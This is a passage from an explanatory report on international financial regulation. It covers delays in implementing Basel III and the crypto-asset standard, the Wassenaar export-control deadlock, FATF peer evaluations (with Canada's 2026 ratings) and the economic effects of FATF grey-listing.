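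In March 2026 the regulators started again with a package that would give the largest lenders "relaxed capital requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026). The largest banks would calculate their requirements in one way instead of the current two. Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the proposal. It contained no date for banks to comply, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a deadline, banks' risk teams will struggle to get money and staff to prepare. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalise the rules shortly, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports, but she also gave no date.

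The delay also changed the substance of the American rules. Regulators first planned to make large banks hold considerably more capital, but after three years of opposition they proposed to ease those banks' requirements, even though they were implementing the same Basel text.

The EU has applied most of the final package since January 2025 but postponed the market-risk rules to January 2027 so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors. British regulators moved their start date from January 2026 to January 2027 while they waited to see what the United States would do, and gave banks another year for the new market-risk models. As of December 2026, the United States has yet to adopt its rules.

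This is again a prisoner's dilemma, now over timing, because each country has a reason to wait until the others apply the strict rules. In May 2025 the governors unanimously repeated that they expected everyone to implement the package in full and as soon as possible. The package was already more than two years late, and the EU and the UK kept waiting for the United States.

After a law is passed, many detailed rules may still have to be written. The EU's 2024 banking package gave the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, 139 mandates for technical standards, guidelines and similar texts, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Meeting the Basel Committee's deadline therefore depends on drafting that the Committee does not control.

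### A test in a new technology: banks' crypto-assets

Bank capital changes slowly enough that a three-year delay is tolerable. Delay is harder to tolerate for crypto-assets, because the market can change considerably before a rule takes effect.

The Basel Committee published a discussion paper in December 2019, held public consultations in 2021 and 2022, and adopted a standard in December 2022. The standard divides crypto-assets into two groups. Group 1 contains digital versions of ordinary assets such as bonds, and stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency) that pass a set of tests. Banks treat these more or less like the assets behind them. Group 2 contains everything else, including bitcoin.

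The riskiest holdings in Group 2 have a risk weight of 1,250%, which means a bank must fund them entirely with its own capital. A bank that holds €10 million of such an asset has to count €125 million of risk-weighted assets, and the 8% minimum capital requirement on that amount is €10 million. The bank could therefore lose the whole holding without touching depositors' money. The standard also caps a bank's total Group 2 holdings at 2% of its core capital, and banks are expected to keep them below 1%.

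In July 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) tightened the tests for stablecoins and set the deadline for the amended standard at 1 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. The value of stablecoins in circulation roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and late 2025, and in July 2025 the United States passed a law allowing banks and other companies to issue them. Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* mentions that industry groups asked regulators to pause and revise the standard. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the deadline, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to "expedite" a review of parts of it, citing recent market developments.

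The review has not been quick. The committee noted its progress in February 2026, the governors endorsed it in March, and the committee noted its progress again in May and promised an update later in the year. On 3 December it moved the update to the first quarter of 2027. FinWave Japan, a Japanese financial news site, reports in *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026) that the committee has not said which parts of the standard it is reviewing or decided to change any of them.

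If the committee publishes a draft in March 2027 and allows the normal 90 days for comment, it could hardly adopt a new text before the second half of the year. That would be more than eighteen months after it decided to speed up its work, and members would still have to put the text into national law. The committee could move somewhat faster by shortening the consultation, which it can do in exceptional cases.

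Meanwhile, the 2026 deadline has passed and the standard formally stands. Countries that met it may have to change their rules again, while those that did nothing have lost little. If this happens often, members will learn to wait before implementing new standards.

The FATF brought crypto under its rules more than four years before the Basel Committee adopted its standard. Its job was easier, since it was adding crypto businesses to the list of firms that must know their customers, and it left enforcement to governments, many of which were slow. But its method has a clear advantage in a fast-moving field. The principle that an exchange must identify its customers still applied as stablecoins grew, while a detailed test for which stablecoins are safe needed amending within two years.

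Committees can also respond without writing a standard. In May 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) discussed how frontier AI models could affect banks' cyber security. Its members noted that malicious use of these models might materially change the speed and scale of attacks, and agreed to monitor developments and share what they learn. Supervisors could act on that information immediately, but the agreement places no new duty on banks.

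### When consensus fails: the Wassenaar Arrangement

In these cases, members eventually agreed on a text. The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what can happen when a member has a strong reason not to agree.

Wassenaar is an informal body, founded in 1996, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Russia is a member, but China is not. The members keep common lists of goods to control, and each decides under its own law which exports to license. Experts discuss changes to the lists during the year, and a plenary adopts them by consensus, usually in December.

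In normal times this yearly cycle is quick for an international body, though implementation can be slow here too. In December 2013 the members added software for breaking into computers to the list. When American officials proposed a rule in 2015 to implement this, security researchers protested that it would also cover the tools they used to find and fix flaws. The United States went back to Wassenaar and won exemptions for this kind of work in December 2017. Its own rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

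After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments began using export controls to keep advanced technology from the Russian army. But under the body's consensus rule, Russia could block any addition to the lists, including controls aimed at itself. The plenaries since then have made only minor changes, and proposals on advanced chips and quantum computers have stalled.

The other members went ahead without a common decision. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, introduced their own controls. Spain began to control exports of quantum computers in 2023, and France, the UK, Canada and the United States followed in 2024. Several of these rules use the same technical threshold, starting at 34 working qubits (the basic units of a quantum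 computer), so the governments had evidently coordinated. In September 2025 the EU added quantum and chip technologies to its common list, although Wassenaar had not formally adopted them.

These parallel controls work reasonably well for the countries involved. The American rule of 2024 lets companies export the listed items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which gives other governments a reason to match them. Because no treaty prevented it, a willing group could act within about eighteen months. However, exporters must check several national lists for small differences, and Wassenaar members outside the group lost their say in the rules. The group also has no regular procedure for the next revision.

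Like Wassenaar, the Basel Committee and the FATF work by consensus and had Russia as a member, but the war did not stop their work. Their work was less directly related to the war, and they could exclude Russia from meetings. The BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its meetings in March 2022, and the FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Wassenaar's founding document has no procedure for suspending a member, and its members take all decisions by consensus, so Russia could block an attempt to add one.

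## Checking members by peer evaluation

A government can adopt a standard and then do little to enforce it. While the Basel Committee's reviews focus on members' written rules, the FATF also judges whether a country's laws work in practice.

### How the FATF evaluates a country

A mutual evaluation takes more than a year. The timings below come from the October 2024 version of the FATF's procedures, which it has since amended.

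The FATF's president confirms a team of assessors at least seven months before they visit the country under review. The team usually has five or six members, including at least one expert each on law, financial regulation and law enforcement. Most are officials from other FATF members, and all must first complete a training course. Staff from the FATF's secretariat support the team and draft the legal analysis. Three outside reviewers, from different countries than the assessors, check the quality of the drafts but cannot change them.

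At about the same time, the country fills in a questionnaire about its laws. The country has to prove that it complies. Assessors normally re-examine compliance with a Recommendation only if the country's system or the standard has changed since the last evaluation. Otherwise the old rating stands. Other governments can report how well the country has cooperated with them, and the country can reply. The assessors then decide which areas to examine most closely, if possible in agreement with the country.

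The country receives a first draft of the legal analysis five months before the visit and a second one, with preliminary ratings, two months later. Between the two drafts, it sends evidence that its system works, such as statistics and example cases.

The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days. The assessors spend nine or ten of them meeting ministries, police, supervisors, banks and other businesses. If they think an official's presence would make a business less frank, they can ask to meet it alone. They spend the remaining days drafting and agreeing on preliminary ratings, and give the country a written summary of their main findings before they leave.

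At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary discusses the report. In that time, the country comments on two full drafts and meets the assessors to try to resolve disagreements. All members receive the revised draft six weeks before the plenary, and the heads of a working group choose five to seven issues to debate. The plenary spends three or four hours on the report. It can change the assessors' text only by consensus, so a country that wants a better rating has to persuade all the other members.

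After the plenary adopts the report, members and regional bodies have two weeks to raise serious quality problems. If at least two of them raise the same problem, the FATF may have to look at the report again. Otherwise it publishes the report. The country normally has to report on its progress three years later.

### Two scales, and Canada's ratings on them

The first scale measures technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the necessary laws and institutions. For each of the 40 Recommendations, the country is rated compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The second scale measures effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves 11 outcomes, such as successfully prosecuting money launderers. For each outcome, effectiveness is rated high, substantial, moderate or low.

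Canada's latest FATF evaluation took 14 months and included a three-week visit in November 2025, and the assessors dealt with more than 700 people, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026). Reuters' *Global financial crime auditors visit Canada after record bank fine* (2025) reports that they interviewed executives at TD Bank, among others. TD had paid $3 billion the year before to settle an American money-laundering case. The plenary adopted the report in June 2026, and the FATF published it on 29 September.

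On the technical scale, the FATF's *Canada* page gives 16 Recommendations as compliant, 20 as largely compliant, four as partially compliant and none as non-compliant. The ratings for effectiveness are less flattering:

| Outcome | Canada's effectiveness, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Understanding risks and coordinating policy | Substantial |
| 2. Cooperating with other countries | Substantial |
| 3. Supervision and controls in banks and other financial firms | Moderate |
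| 4. The same for other businesses, such as estate agents | Moderate |
| 5. Preventing the misuse of companies and trusts | Moderate |
| 6. Using financial intelligence | Substantial |
| 7. Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | Moderate |
| 8. Confiscating criminals' assets | Moderate |
| 9. Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing | Substantial |
| 10. Stopping terrorists from raising and moving money | Substantial |
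| 11. Stopping the financing of weapons of mass destruction | Substantial |

If we count the top two grades on each scale as a pass, Canada earned a pass on 36 of the 40 Recommendations (90%) but on only six of the 11 outcomes (55%).

Canada's laws were only partially compliant, and its effectiveness only moderate, in four areas: confiscation, the ownership of companies, the supervision of financial firms and the supervision of other businesses. Its results on prosecution were also only moderate, even though its money-laundering offence is fully compliant and its investigators' powers are largely compliant. Evaluating its laws alone would not have revealed this weakness.

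The assessors also criticised the treatment of lawyers, who handle property deals and company formations but fall outside Canada's anti-money-laundering law. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the rules covering them in 2015, partly to protect lawyers' duties to their clients. Law societies supervise lawyers instead, and the assessors found this supervision uneven. Assessors can point out such a gap, but the government may not be free to close it as they would like.

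Brownell (2026), in *Canada dodged the money-laundering 'grey list'—but banks remain a weak spot*, reports that the assessors found Canada's enforcement at banks below the international standard. The word "dodged" in the headline somewhat overstates how close Canada came to being listed. One of the tests for starting the process that leads to the grey list is 15 or more ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant. Canada had four, and it was far from meeting the other tests too.

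Canada was much closer to the threshold for "enhanced" follow-up. Under the October 2024 procedures, a country crosses it with five partially compliant ratings or with moderate effectiveness on six outcomes. Canada had four partially compliant ratings and moderate effectiveness on five outcomes, so one worse rating on either scale would have been enough. It met none of the other triggers, such as a single non-compliant rating.

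That one rating matters because the two kinds of follow-up differ in who checks the country's progress. In enhanced follow-up, experts from other members analyse it and the FATF publishes their analysis. In regular follow-up, the country assesses its own progress on effectiveness, and the FATF does not publish that assessment.

After its 2016 evaluation, Canada went into enhanced follow-up, the stricter kind, and FATF (2021) raised its ratings on six Recommendations. On one of them, which covers banks that rely on other firms to check their customers, Canada went from non-compliant to compliant. All these ratings were of Canada's laws, and nobody assessed how effective its measures were again until the visit in 2025.

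### What changed in the 2024 round

The FATF evaluates its members in rounds and uses the same method throughout each round. Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average, which is why Canada waited from 2016 to 2026 for a new report. The round that began in 2024 is supposed to take six years. According to the FATF (2022), the order in which it evaluates countries depends on how old the last evaluation is, how serious the country's risks are, and how large its economy and financial sector are.

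The country now gets a list of priorities, called Key Recommended Actions, along with its ratings. Assessors should normally choose no more than two or three for each weak outcome. The country has three years to carry them out, and the FATF classifies each one as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If any action is only partly addressed or not addressed, the FATF sends a high-level mission to meet the country's ministers. It can then publicly declare the country insufficiently compliant and, eventually, consider suspending its membership.

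The new timetable looks only just feasible. The FATF expects to discuss two or three reports at each of its three annual plenaries, or six to nine a year. It has 38 member countries, so a full round of discussions would take about four to six and a half years. The plenary adopted three reports in February 2026, on Austria, Italy and Singapore, and two in June, on Canada and Türkiye. At that pace, a full round would take about five years.

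### The Basel Committee's assessments

Under the Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), experts from other members review a jurisdiction's rules, list the deviations from the Basel text and estimate how much each one matters. The committee also uses the programme to monitor whether members adopt its standards on time and whether the rules produce the intended results (Basel Committee, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2014).

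The Basel assessments use four grades, which National Law Review's *Basel Publishes Assessment Reports for the European Union and United States* (2014) lists as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. Each component of the standard gets a grade, and so does the jurisdiction as a whole.

The committee's first reviews, between October 2012 and June 2014, found Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada compliant, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). On 5 December 2014, the committee published its reports on the United States and the EU. It rated the United States largely compliant overall, although it found the country's securitisation rules and one of its methods for market risk materially non-compliant. It rated the EU materially non-compliant overall. Everywhere else had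 better results, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

The EU received a low overall grade even though 12 of its 14 components had passed. Mondaq's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework* reports that eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The rules that let banks use their own models for credit risk were materially non-compliant, and those on counterparty credit risk were non-compliant. Because the overall grade is not an average, a deviation that noticeably lowers the capital of large banks can outweigh a dozen components that pass.

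Regulation Tomorrow explains that the worst grade came from an exemption for certain derivatives. A bank's derivative contract with a company loses value when the company's credit gets worse, even if the company never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this risk, but EU law exempted contracts with many of their customers, including most industrial companies.

The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) welcomed the programme but pointed out that the EU applies the Basel rules to all of its 8,000 banks, although the committee designed them for large international ones. The EU was therefore stricter than it had to be in one respect, but this doesn't justify the exemption, because the exemption also helped the large international banks.

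The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reports that the credit rating agency Fitch thought the EU would find it hard to comply fully, because it would have to amend its main regulation on bank capital. Despite receiving the lowest overall grade the committee had given, the EU kept the exemption, and kept it again ten years later in its 2024 banking package.

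Elsewhere the reviews had more effect than the grades suggest. Several members amended their rules during the reviews, and the reviewers took account of amendments made before a cut-off date. A rulebook graded "compliant" may therefore have had deviations a few months earlier. An approaching review gives a regulator a good reason to fix mistakes that it has the power to fix. The EU's exemption was a deliberate choice by legislators, and a bad grade gave them less reason to change it.

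After reviewing the capital rules, the committee turned to the liquidity rules, which require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. It later reviewed the rules on stable funding and on large exposures to a single borrower.

### What evaluation achieves

The best evidence on the FATF's results is its own overview of the latest evaluations, published in April 2022, which covered 120 countries, including many that belong only to regional bodies (FATF 2022). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), the overview found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations in their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012.

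This is a large improvement, but the comparison is rough because the FATF rewrote both its Recommendations and its evaluation method in between. We also can't credit all of the improvement to evaluation, because countries wanted to stay off the grey list and some would have passed these laws anyway.

Results in practice were much worse. Countries struggled to prosecute high-profile cross-border cases and to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies and trusts. In 97% of the countries, private firms' efforts to prevent money laundering had only low or moderate effectiveness. In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), the ministers noted "with concern" that not all countries had effective measures, and pledged to fix the significant gaps in their own laws.

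The two Canadian reports show the same pattern. In the FATF's *Canada's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the assessors asked for more supervision of estate agents and of dealers in precious metals and stones. In 2026 a new team asked for better supervision of the same two sectors. Over the same period, Canada went from non-compliant to largely compliant on the Recommendations that set out these businesses' duties.

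Peer evaluation seems to be good at getting laws passed but much less good at getting them enforced. A legislature can copy a missing clause from another country in one session, but complex prosecutions need trained investigators, money and several years.

### Criticisms and reforms

The most serious criticism is that nobody knows whether the system reduces crime. In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter studied the evaluations and found little evidence that countries with better ratings had less money laundering. Evaluators had no reliable estimate of how much money criminals launder, so they could not tell whether the amount had fallen.

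The effectiveness scale, which the FATF introduced in 2013, was a real improvement on checking laws alone. But *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), by the same three researchers, argued that the new ratings were still unconvincing because they relied heavily on what authorities did, and on data too thin to show what difference those actions made.

Prosecution figures illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a country convicts 100 money launderers one year and 200 the next. Its police may have improved, or there may be twice as many launderers to catch. Assessors can read the case files, and an experienced prosecutor's opinion of them is useful, but it is a judgement about how well the authorities work and does not measure how much crime they prevent. None of the changes made for the 2024 round solves this problem.

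Another complaint is that governments write laws to please the assessors. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the 2022 stocktake showed that countries had largely treated reform as a "check the box" exercise. Under the FATF's rules, assessors count a law if it is in force by the end of their visit, so a government can improve its technical rating by rushing a bill through a few weeks earlier.

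The effectiveness scale makes it less rewarding to pass laws just before an evaluation, because a law that came into force last month has not yet produced any cases. The FATF has also tried to deal with this practice through the new priority actions, many of which concern results. In a leaflet, the FATF (2022) presented the new procedures as a response to the weaker results of the previous round. It is too early to know whether they work, because the FATF published the first two reports of the new round in December 2025 and the three-year deadlines have not yet arrived.

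Critics also suspect countries of bargaining over their ratings. A country can do this when it comments on the several drafts, meets the assessors in private and speaks in the plenary. It may have a lot to gain if, like Canada, it is one rating away from enhanced follow-up. The assessors could also be reluctant to be harsh because their own countries will be evaluated in turn.

Some of this contact is necessary, since assessors who spend three weeks in a country will get things wrong. The FATF limits the bargaining in three ways. A country needs consensus to change a rating in the plenary, the outside reviewers' comments go to both sides, and other members can challenge a report after its adoption if the ratings don't fit the analysis. It is hard to judge how well these safeguards work, because the drafts and discussions are confidential and outsiders who read the final ratings cannot count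 how many were raised during the review.

The last criticism is that evaluations require many experts and happen too rarely. A team of five or six for each of 38 countries means roughly 200 expert assignments per round, not counting reviewers and follow-up. Governments have to release experienced officials for this work, often the same people they need for their own cases. With a ten-year cycle, ratings can also become out of date long before the next evaluation.

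The six-year cycle should keep the ratings more up to date, but it requires the same work in less time. To compensate, the FATF lets old technical ratings stand where nothing has changed, and asks assessors to keep the main report to 100 pages. It has also set a minimum contribution of experts for each member. Members that have not met it by June 2031 will have to pay for the shortfall.

### What peers cannot see

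Assessors depend on the country for most of what they learn. The country drafts the programme for the visit, and although assessors can ask for more meetings and documents, it may redact parts of the documents. If the country withholds information, they can give it a worse rating, since it has to show that it meets the standards. If it misses deadlines, the FATF's president can write to the minister, or the team can finish the report without the missing material. But the assessors cannot search an office or seize a file, and they come by invitation, unlike inspectors who have a right of entry under a treaty.

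Peer evaluations also judge states rather than firms. The assessors in Canada could interview TD's executives, but they were rating Canada. American authorities, who had legal powers to demand the bank's records and punish it, established what TD had done wrong and obtained the $3 billion. A peer evaluation can show whether a country's supervisors are generally competent and still miss serious misconduct at one of its largest banks.

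The Basel Committee's reviewers have a similar blind spot, because two banks can follow identical rules and still report different numbers. The committee tested this in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), for which 32 large international banks estimated the risk of lending to the same borrowers. Most of the estimates were fairly close, but at the extremes, banks with the same loans and capital could report capital ratios of 8% or 12%, against a benchmark of 10%. Comparing rulebooks would not have revealed these differences. Even in this test, the banks made the estimates themselves, and the committee published the results without naming them.

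## Acting on a bad evaluation: public lists, market pressure and exclusion

The FATF's main sanction is to publish the names of countries whose controls have failed. It cannot fine a government or close a bank, and leaves banks, investors and other governments to decide how to treat the listed countries. The Basel Committee has no such list and depends largely on national regulators' power to keep foreign banks out of their markets.

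### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying countries that obstructed the fight against money laundering, for instance by maintaining strict bank secrecy or refusing to help foreign investigators. It reviewed 47 countries and territories and declared 23 of them "non-cooperative". The first 15 names, published in June 2000, included Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. When Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar did too little to reform, the FATF asked its members to take countermeasures against them.

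Most countries hurried to get off the list. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama passed new laws and left it within a year. Russia left in October 2002 and joined the FATF eight months later. Myanmar was the last to leave, in October 2006.

By then the FATF had not added a country to its list for five years. Many of the listed countries were small financial centres, and they objected that a group of richer states had judged them by criteria its own members did not have to meet. The IMF and the World Bank, to which most of the listed countries belonged, wanted assessments to be uniform, cooperative and voluntary. In 2002 they agreed to help assess countries against the FATF's standards, on condition that the FATF did not start a new round of listing.

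The FATF later set up a review group for high-risk countries. In 2009, G20 leaders asked the FATF to name these countries publicly, and it published the first of its current lists in February 2010. It now usually lists a country on the basis of an ordinary mutual evaluation, which FATF members also undergo. The FATF has since listed several of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

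### From evaluation to listing

These are the main steps in the FATF's procedures for the current round, which it has amended several times:

1. **Referral.** The FATF refers a country for review if it fails 15 of the 40 Recommendations, or three of the six most basic ones, such as making money laundering a crime and reporting suspicious transactions. Poor results also count: low effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes is enough, as is low or moderate effectiveness on nine, if at least two are low. A government can also nominate a country, as the United States did with Pakistan, which then spent more than four years on the grey list.

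2. **Observation.** The country normally has a year to work on the priority actions from its evaluation. If it has fully or largely addressed every one of them by the end, the FATF closes the review without listing it.

3. **Action plan and grey list.** Otherwise, experts from other countries draw up a plan with deadlines in consultation with the country. A senior politician commits to the plan, the plenary adopts it, and the FATF adds the country to the grey list.

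4. **Call for action.** If a country refuses to commit to a plan or leaves most of it undone, the FATF can put it on the "black list". It first asks other countries to apply enhanced due diligence, which means extra checks on customers and payments. If that fails, it can ask for countermeasures, such as closing branches of the country's banks.

5. **Removal.** Once a grey-listed country has completed its plan, a team of at least five people visits it, usually for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The plenary then decides by consensus whether to remove it.

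A country on the grey list has therefore agreed to the plan that comes with the listing. It had good reason to agree, because refusing would have put it on course for the black list. If members can't reach consensus on a change, the country keeps its current status, which may protect it from a harsher listing or delay its removal from the list.

The process is slow. The FATF added four countries to the grey list in 2026, each 17 to 20 months after its evaluation. To move faster on virtual assets, the FATF started a targeted review in October 2026 of the jurisdictions where these assets matter most, and it plans to publish the first results in June 2027.

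### The lists after October 2026

| List | What the FATF asks of other countries | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, countermeasures | Restrict business with the country, for instance by refusing its banks' branches | Iran, North Korea |
| Black list, enhanced due diligence | Carry out extra checks | Myanmar |
| Grey list | Consider the FATF's findings when they assess risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

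The FATF (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. On 30 October, the plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left these 18. The four had been on the list for two to four years.

Monaco's case is fairly typical. Moneyval, the European regional body, adopted a critical evaluation of the country in December 2022. Monaco passed a series of laws during its observation period, but the FATF still listed it in June 2024. The action plan was mostly about results. Monaco had to send other countries more requests to seize criminals' assets, impose tougher penalties, and give its investigators and courts more staff.

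In June 2026 the FATF found Monaco's plan substantially complete. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) describes this as a preliminary pass, since the visit was still to come. The FATF removed Monaco from the list in October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Monaco had spent 28 months on the list, and almost four years had passed since its evaluation.

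Vietnam has been on the FATF's grey list since June 2023. All ten items in its plan were due by May 2025, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In October 2026 the FATF threatened to consider "next steps" unless it saw tangible improvement by its next plenary, in February 2027. Cameroon and Haiti have also missed all their deadlines, but the FATF credited them with continued progress and only encouraged them to finish.

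Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) reports that Myanmar, for example, committed to a plan in February 2020, had left most of the work undone when the plan expired in September 2021, and was placed on the black list in October 2022.

Iran has left most of its 2016 action plan undone. Sanctions had already cut it off from most foreign banks, so it had less to lose from a listing than Monaco did. The pressure still had some effect. Iran ratified two UN conventions that the FATF had asked it to join, on organised crime and terrorist financing, but the FATF considers Iran's reservations too broad, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026).

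### How a listing reaches a bank

The FATF does not ask for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it warns in its statement against "derisking", or cutting off whole classes of customers to avoid risk. But regulators pass the list on to banks, which have their own reasons to be cautious.

On the day of the October decision, the US Treasury's financial crime agency told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to include a grey-listing in their risk assessments, even though the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence.

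The EU goes further by turning the findings of the FATF, an informal body, into a legal duty for its banks. EU law requires the European Commission to identify high-risk countries, as the Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains, and banks in the EU must apply enhanced due diligence to customers and transactions involving them. The Commission's list largely follows the FATF's, and the Commission added Monaco to it in 2025.

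The effect is greatest on correspondent banking, in which a bank holds an account at a foreign bank so that it can make payments in that bank's currency. Suppose a New York bank earns $50,000 a year from the account of a small bank in Nepal and spends $20,000 checking its payments. After Nepal is listed, the New York bank checks them more closely, which costs another $40,000 a year. It now loses $10,000 a year and risks a fine if it misses something, so it closes the account. The small bank must find another correspondent, probably at a higher price, or stop making dollar payments.

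Nepalese banks and exporters then complain to their government because they want the country off the list. No one has to order the New York bank to do anything, and the bank does not have to care whether Nepal reforms.

### What the studies find

The best-known estimate comes from the IMF. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other inflows, which include bank loans, by 3.6%.

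Listed countries differ from others even before they are listed. The FATF picks them for their weak institutions, which may also put off investors, and some have a war or a banking crisis as well. If we simply compare listed with unlisted countries, we may blame the list for losses that would have happened anyway.

Kida and Paetzold dealt with this by using an algorithm to choose control variables from a long list, keeping those that helped predict either capital flows or listing. This is more reliable than choosing a few controls by hand, but it can't correct for unmeasured factors, such as investors' private knowledge of a corruption scandal.

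Comparing the months just before and after the listing could also make the effect look too small. The evaluation comes out more than a year before the listing, so banks may start to withdraw early, and the comparison would miss this.

In the newest study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) try to deal with both problems. They compared each country's flows around its listing with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been, again using an algorithm to select the controls, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

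For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, Kida and Paetzold's average would mean $7.6 billion less in annual inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui's range would mean $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less if the effect lasted all year. The newer estimates are more credible for the effect of the listing itself, because they better separate it from what banks had already done in anticipation. The effect they find is still large for a statement with no legal force.

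Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. After countries left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, probably because correspondent banking relationships are expensive to rebuild.

Other researchers found less. Lagarda and Verastegui review several earlier studies:

- Kudrle (2009) looked at 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, mostly the years of the first blacklist, and found little systematic effect on their share of world finance.

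- Farias and de Almeida (2014) found negligible short-run effects on stock markets and exchange rates.

- Collin and colleagues (2016) used monthly data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but there was no consistent effect on the payments they sent.

- Balakina and colleagues (2017) used annual data on 126 countries and found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims.

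The studies that found no effect mostly relied on annual data, in which a change over a few months is easy to miss, or on broad market prices. The evidence therefore favours a real effect on money coming in, though its size is uncertain and varies widely between countries.

A loss of capital is only useful if it leads governments to reform. The best evidence on this is Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF requires faster than other countries did. She attributes this to banks and investors, who moved money away from listed countries and so raised the cost of delay.

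It is harder to show that the new laws achieve anything. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, at an economic cost. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure, not whether money laundering has fallen. The action plans now include more prosecutions and seizures as well as laws, which should help, but nobody has good data on money laundering itself.

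### Who bears the cost

Some of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with money laundering. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. The FATF's lists are only one cause, alongside low profits and large American fines. Poor countries with small banking markets had the fewest alternatives. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including one that carried a large share of the money Somalis abroad sent home. Somalia was not on the grey list at the time, so banks can withdraw from a country without a listing.

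Derisking can also defeat its own purpose. When a bank closes an account, the customer may turn to cash or an unlicensed dealer, and investigators can't easily trace those payments.

In 2001 the FATF adopted a special recommendation against the misuse of charities for terrorist financing, which later became Recommendation 8. It described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable", and some governments used it to justify controls on critics. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend association board members who were facing terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors bring such charges against many peaceful activists. The government presented the law as a response to Türkiye's FATF evaluation, although the FATF had not asked for this power.

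Powerful states rarely face listing. In 2016, the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership because Americans could easily set up a company without revealing who controlled it, a serious gap in the world's largest financial market. The United States still had too few bad ratings for referral, which depended on the number of bad ratings regardless of how much foreign money passed through a country. Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it.

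Tom Keatinge, a financial crime expert quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wants higher standards for financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows". In *Soft Law, Hard Consequences*, Bello (2026) blames the FATF's gap in effectiveness on politics rather than the lack of legal force. Governments sometimes confirm that politics plays a part, as in 2021, when India's foreign minister said that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts.

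The FATF has responded to most of these complaints:

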